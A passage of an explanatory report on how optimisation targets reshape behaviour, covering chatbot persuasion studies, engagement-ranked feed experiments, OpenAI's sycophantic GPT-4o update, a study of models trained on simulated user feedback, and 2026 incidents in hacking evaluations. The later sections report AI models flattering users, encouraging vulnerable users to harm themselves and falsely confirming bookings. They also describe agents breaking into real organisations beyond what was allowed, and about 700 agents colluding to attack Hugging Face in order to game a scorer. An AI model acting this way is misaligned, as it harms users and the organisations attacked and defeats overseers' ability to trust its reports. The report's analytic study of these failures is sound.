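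One reason was that the covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. When the chatbot did raise the subject, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

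But the shortage doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open effect. Users in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which for some of them had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. Those instructions moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when the conversation is about the subject.

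Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have a larger effect and alienate more users.

The contrast with open debate is large because chatbots are very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such results have not carried over to the real world. The covert experiment suggests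 this is partly because people seldom have these conversations unless someone pays them to. Velez and colleagues note that elections and voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

These results count against the fear that a company could quietly move its users' politics by adding a few lines to a chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about steering, in which a system improves its own score by changing people, because nobody trained this chatbot on whether it changed opinions, and its instructions told it to be restrained. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, models trained specifically for persuasion were up to 51 per cent more convincing than models without that training. If the same gain applied to covert persuasion, the effect would still be only about 0.05 standard deviations.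 A recommender, however, doesn't have to wait for a suitable moment in a conversation, because it chooses every item in the feed and can learn from the response to each one.

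## What experiments on social media feeds show

When someone opens a social media app, the platform has to pick a few dozen posts out of thousands and put them in order. Most large platforms do this by predicting engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. A model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on a given post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

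score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights, and so decide what the feed optimises.

### Scoring a post

Twitter published its weights in 2023. As Social Media Today listed them, a like counted 0.5, a retweet counted 1, and clicking into a post's conversation and then replying or liking counted 11. With those three weights and invented probabilities for one user, two posts would score as follows:

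| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Insult aimed at a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Click into the conversation and reply or like | 11 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| **Score** | | **0.165** | **0.375** |

The formula ranks the insult above the photo, even though it doesn't include anger. The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but is more likely to join an argument about the insult, and the formula gives conversation 22 times the weight of a like.

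The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the likes a post has already collected. In the platform's more recent code, the weight on reporting a post is 468 times the size of the weight on liking it, because reports are rare and a tiny predicted probability would otherwise have no effect on the ranking. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, describes a popular misunderstanding that one report cancels 468 likes.

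A published formula doesn't reveal much about what a feed does. Arvind Narayanan, in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that Twitter withheld its trained models to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet reached a particular person. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but their reach may have grown by more or less than that, because it depends on how users respond and what the system learns from those responses. Measuring the actual effect requires an experiment or access to a company's internal research.

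### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Facebook changed what its News Feed rewarded. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would favour posts that started conversations, with more from friends and family and less from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, since research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking to one another. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to report another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

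The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set these values, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a document quoted by KEYT. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction.

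That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share had no text, the list earned 545,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

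Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). This was adversarial Goodhart on a large scale. The survey had asked people about the interactions they valued, and parties then wrote posts to produce whatever interactions scored well.

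These reports are some of the most direct evidence of exo-feedback from a feed, but they rely on what publishers and parties said about themselves. The Polish figure is an estimate by the party's own staff. Measured figures have other problems. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its algorithm. Another study, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that Republican groups gained more than Democratic ones, even though the Democratic groups posted more often. Its researchers said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Facebook's spokesman replied to the Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades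 before the company existed.

The change worked by the company's main measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined as Zuckerberg had predicted. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse. According to the internal memos, people found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy, but the harm from rewarding reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

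The company's data scientists traced part of the harm to one component of the score, which promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. These tests are especially useful because they altered a single part of the objective. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the metric that had caused the problem.

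### Do people want angry posts?

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that people see angry posts because they like them. A similar argument has some support in the case of YouTube. Studies found that viewers of extremist channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, though critics had long blamed YouTube's recommendations. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter to separate what users choose from what the ranking adds.

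In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. Researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Because participants had chosen the accounts in the chronological feed themselves, any difference between the sets came from the ranking.

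| Tweets chosen by the ranking, compared with the chronological feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

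Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. Readers felt slightly happier when they read the ranked tweets, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back.

So the defence holds better for the feed as a whole than for political tweets. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time with the ranked feed. But users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so their stated preferences about political content conflicted with those revealed by their behaviour.

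The team simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. These were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the tweets Twitter had chosen. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. People apparently wanted less hostility towards their own side but did not much mind hostility towards their opponents. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some political bias belongs to the reflective system 2 as well as to the impulsive system 1, so ranking by what people say they want would not remove all of it.

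A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem, but it added a value that users had not asked for. The problem may also be smaller on a real platform, which could search for civil posts from the other side that the user would welcome. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

The audit measured readers' feelings at one moment, so it can't show whether they lasted. It may also understate the effect of ranking, because ranking influences the chronological feed too. Over the years, people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn what kinds of posts it promotes.

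### Switching the ranking off, and on

Lasting effects on attitudes have been harder to find. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Companion experiments that reduced reshares, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements also found no effect on attitudes.

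The reshare experiment could show only how removing reshares affected the people who stopped seeing them. It could not show how reshares influence what parties post, because a Polish party choosing its tone would still have been writing for all the users who still saw reshares. The result therefore does not refute Facebook's internal critics, who had blamed reshares for much of the trouble.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a feed's ranking algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In summer 2023 they recruited users of X, formerly Twitter, through the polling company YouGov. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, and the rest used the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for seven weeks, and then surveyed 4,965 of them. This amounted to two experiments, one on switching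 the algorithm on for chronological users and one on switching it off for algorithmic users.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
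| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on moved the three political attitudes by about 5 to 7 points in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off changed none of these significantly. On the Zelensky question, switching it off produced a fall of 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 3. This rules out a fall as large as the 7-point rise from switching it on, but not one of 2 or 3 points. People who switched the ranking on ended up close to those who had used the ranked feed all along, as one would expect if the earlier exposure had a lasting effect.

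The most likely explanation is that people follow accounts they discover through the ranking and keep following them afterwards. Users who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so someone who then turned the ranking off would keep seeing those posts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the Meta experiments tested the effect of removing a ranking that had already shaped whom people followed. That would explain a null result even if the ranking had influenced users earlier.

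The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups. People who had picked the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but they may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they wanted over what they read. Another limitation is that the estimates of feed content come from a few hundred people.

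When the ranking was switched on, people became more conservative on certain questions without changing their party or coming to dislike the other party more. The combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, changed by only 0.004 standard deviations. Most of the shift in attitudes seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Well-being did not change significantly.

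We can't attribute all of this to the engagement objective, because the two feeds differ in many ways. The ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In this experiment, its posts had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It showed posts from news organisations 58 per cent less often and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more likely to appear, but liberal posts were only 3 per cent more likely.

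An engagement objective could produce that slant if conservative posts attracted more replies. The boost for paying subscribers or a decision by the platform's owner, Elon Musk, could also produce it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. This is evidence against Musk being the only cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from other causes. The experiment is good evidence that X's ranking as a whole changed some people's opinions in 2023, but much weaker evidence about which part of the ranking was responsible.

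### Moving hostile posts down

A narrower experiment leaves a platform's ranking in place and changes the position of only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran one on X with a browser extension and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension could move any post that had at least four of them.

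The 1,256 participants used the extension for ten days in the summer of 2024, and it left their feeds unchanged for the first three. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what they saw. The extension then moved these posts far down one group's feeds, which cut exposure by 91 per cent, and added more of them to another group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Each group had its own control group.

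Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects in the two experiments were in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. While participants were scrolling, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more, though the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

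This experiment shows that hostile content can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that engagement ranking puts that content in their feeds. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, so a ranking might promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. In the Twitter audit, however, the political tweets that the ranking selected were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. The studies took place more than a year apart and measured different things, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

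Moving the posts had no significant effect on how much people reposted, liked or used X. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in their control group, and a larger study might have shown that this drop was significant.

### Five alternative rankings

A larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), has since tested several such changes on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 participants for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Participants kept the platform's usual ranking or received one of five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second did the same and also demoted toxic posts. A third replaced political posts with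 ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from a politically varied list of sources.

Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. All five point estimates were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant: adding news, and promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones. The team found no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or well-being.

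Changing the platform's own ranking reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't be assumed to have found the best available trade-off between its business and the public good. X's scoring may also explain the increase there. The weights X published in 2023 rewarded predicted actions such as replies far more than time, so a new ranking could lower the score X was maximising and still keep people on the site for longer.

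Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the two changes that clearly reduced polarisation, so a designer who optimised for the polarisation index would have picked a feed that people enjoyed less. Promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience. This combination looks like the better candidate, although the study was not designed to rank the five changes.

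### How much do small effects matter?

These effects are small. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile. The researchers prefer to compare their 1.5 degrees with the long-run trend in the United States, where the gap in warmth has widened by around 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, the effect equals about two and a half years of polarisation. Both descriptions are correct, but the second sounds more impressive, largely because the trend is slow.

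Even so, a change of ranking can reach everyone on a platform and stay in place indefinitely, unlike most attempts to reduce polarisation. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees from other methods, but these were mostly single sessions, and it is doubtful that their effects lasted. The browser extension also didn't work on phones, where most social media use happens, so it changed only part of what participants saw.

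A more serious limitation is that all these experiments compare users who share a platform. Suppose that without engagement ranking, 10 of every 100 posts people saw would be hostile (the figures here are invented). Ranking rewards hostility, so users write more hostile posts. Chronological feeds now contain 15 hostile posts in every 100, and ranked feeds contain 18. An experiment that moves some users to the chronological feed will find a difference of 3, although the full effect of ranking is 8. The other 5 appear in the feeds of both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups cannot detect them, however many users take part.

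Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, because people who post would adapt to it and less polarised users share less polarising posts. The Facebook documents make it plausible that people who post would adapt. If the Polish party really moved to 80 per cent negative posts because of a ranking, a different ranking might have moved it back. But nobody has measured this, and the effect could be smaller than expected, for example if people found new ways to provoke others that the classifier missed.

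Theory is of limited help in estimating the size of the effect. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models content creators who drift towards the opinions of the audience a recommender gives them. When the recommender only matches people with content they agree with, creators form opinion clusters. The model assumes this drift, so the result shows where such behaviour would lead but not how strong it is. Measuring its strength would require changing the ranking for a whole country or language community and observing how creators there responded.

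### A reminder to go to bed

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a recommender can also adapt to an attempt to restrain it. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports on a random sample of 200,000 users, half of whom had been assigned to a group eligible for the campaign.

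Between one and five in the morning, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for that group. The bonus stopped once a user had received a reminder. About 18 per cent of the group had a reminder in their feeds during the week, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent across the whole treatment group, and total use by 2.18 per cent. The platform ended the campaign after a week, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the campaign did not cover. These two results make an error in the randomisation unlikely.

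The researchers think that responses to the reminders corrected the recommender's underestimate of some users' interest in celebrities, and that the recommender then changed the rest of those users' feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent and that of anime by 2.5 per cent, while the shares of books and current affairs fell. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most.

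This account fits the persistence better than the idea that people just enjoyed the novelty, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers did not observe the model updating. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, far less than gaming, whereas a larger gain would be expected if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the celebrities had worked as advertising. For people who received a reminder because of the bonus, the implied effect was a 93 per cent rise in late-night use, which is surprisingly large for a video of under 30 seconds.

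Whatever the mechanism, the campaign's designers tried to change users' behaviour but treated the recommender as fixed. The recommender scored videos by predicted actions such as viewing, liking and sharing. If it learned from the reminders as the researchers propose, then when a viewer watched one at three in the morning and kept watching, that counted as evidence of a good match. The data did not include the hours of sleep the campaign was meant to protect.

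## Chatbots and agents in deployment

A social media feed can only rank what people have posted, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it to win users' approval changes what it tells them. Companies also run language models as agents, which act on a computer on their own, sometimes for hours or days. An agent's instructions can be wrong about where it is working and whom its actions will affect, so the gap can cause harm even though nobody is trying to please a user.

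### How ratings become a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. It takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate good answers from people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People at the company decide how much each signal counts, as with the weights in a feed.

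In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but someone who rates advice as soon as they have read it can't yet know how it will turn out.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot an angry resignation letter they plan to send tonight. The chatbot could suggest waiting until morning, which scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. It could instead praise the letter as brave, which scores 0.5 on the main signal and has a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up. The reward is a weighted sum of the main signal's score and the chance of a thumbs-up. All the figures here are invented.

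| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs-up | "Wait until morning" | "How brave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The cautious reply still scores higher if the company only adds the thumbs-up signal or only reduces the weight on the main signal. If it makes both changes, the flattering reply scores higher. A company that tests each change separately could find nothing wrong with either.

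OpenAI thinks something like this happened to its update, which combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them to win approval). As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains, a sycophantic model adapts its responses to the quirks of whoever is judging them instead of making them better.

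### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease.

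Those figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so if it had learned to flatter users, flattery would also help it do well in the test. In the hospital case, medical records had exposed the software's bad target. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its testers' impressions, which were too vague to outweigh the numbers.

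Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's two accounts explain the mistake differently. In the earlier and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would not penalise flattery that people go on enjoying or come to depend on. The fuller account, published on 2 May, adds two causes, the new thumbs-up reward signal and the way the changes combined. It doesn't report any experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

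OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI also admitted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with this change in use. Flattery could be more dangerous in such conversations than in feedback on an essay, for example if the chatbot praises a user's plan to stop taking medication.

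### Training on simulated users

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the April update with one signal removed, but researchers had already run a similar experiment on small models with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had been through safety training. The model talked with other language models playing users, which rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

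| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style conversation | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
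| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, though the model had almost never shown it at the start. In the booking case, a false confirmation earns a good rating in training but leaves a real traveller at the airport without a ticket.

Most people who tell a chatbot about a drug problem presumably don't want encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A minority, who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly, and the rest rated good advice highly. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them to harm themselves, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't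 mention gullibility.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that ordinary users give a thumbs-up to careful advice 80 per cent of the time and to encouragement 10 per cent of the time, and that for the vulnerable 2 per cent of users the figures are 30 and 90. A model that is careful with everyone gets a thumbs-up in 79 per cent of conversations, and a model that encourages everyone gets one in less than 12 per cent. A model that encourages only the vulnerable and is careful with everyone else gets 80.2 per cent. On a company's dashboard, this would look like an improvement of about one percentage point in user satisfaction over the model that is careful with everyone.

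Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original, because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies. One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations.

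The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, instead of falsely claiming success, the model learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel, which is harder to recognise as dishonest.

When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this "motivated reasoning" and acknowledge that it may not reflect what actually produces a reply. But anyone who relied on the scratchpad to check the model would have read that the harmful replies were meant to help the user.

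The researchers designed the simulated users, so the results may not apply to real ones. They concede that the harmful-advice setting is unrealistic, because its users have a good time and then rate the chatbot more highly. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Still, the argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is plausible. Training on users' ratings also carries the risk that a model learns to tailor its behaviour to particular users, because they tell it about themselves. Training on paid raters' judgements mostly avoids this risk, since the model usually has no information about the rater.

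Unlike the covertly persuasive chatbot, Williams and colleagues' models learned from whether they succeeded, but other models played the users. The GPT-4o update flattered so many real users that they noticed within days. If it had misled only one user in fifty, it might have stayed in place much longer.

### Tests that reached real systems

In each of these cases the model was talking to its intended user, but in 2026 several agents acted on organisations that were not supposed to be part of their task.

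Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. Since the task is to attack the target, the testers turn off the safeguards that would normally block it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth case, from January.

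The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the task as described, breaking into any machine the model could reach would bring it closer to the flag and hurt nobody.

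| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary | It published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica | It broke into another organisation's system and stopped when it realised its mistake |
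| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target | It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records |

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had found this case too recently to study it in as much depth as the others.

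In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it identified two faults in the models themselves. These were biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

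### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

OpenAI's incident, also in July 2026, involved many more agents and a different set of false assumptions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one particular weakness and capture a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method and stated that using one would count as failure.

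The formulation assumed that every task had a solution, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. In optimisation terms, the feasible set for those tasks was empty. A conventional solver would report that no solution exists, but the agents looked for another way to get a passing score.

The formulation also assumed that the agents were isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how OpenAI would score them.

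The agents themselves misunderstood the scoring. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but after reading the benchmark's paper, they concluded that a scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so much of the attack was an attempt to get past a nonexistent check. An agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag.

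Either way, the benchmark result would have been wrong. OpenAI wanted to measure how skilled its agents were at a certain kind of attack, but the benchmark scored them on whether they submitted the right flag, and they had found a way to get it without that skill.

The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions to their tasks. It classed the scorer as the main motive for around 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for around 30 per cent. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents. The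 investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### Formulation, judgement or both

One can argue that the problem lay entirely in how the exercises were formulated. The agents followed instructions in exercises about breaking into computers, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the partner had cut off internet access as intended. On this view, the fix is to build better test environments.

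A good way to test the argument is to correct the formulation and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this by restarting its models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when given more clues that nobody had authorised it, so a better description of the task would probably have prevented much of the harm here. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had originally stopped unprompted, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

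Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output, piece by piece and without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but something about being in the middle of the task made it less likely to do so.

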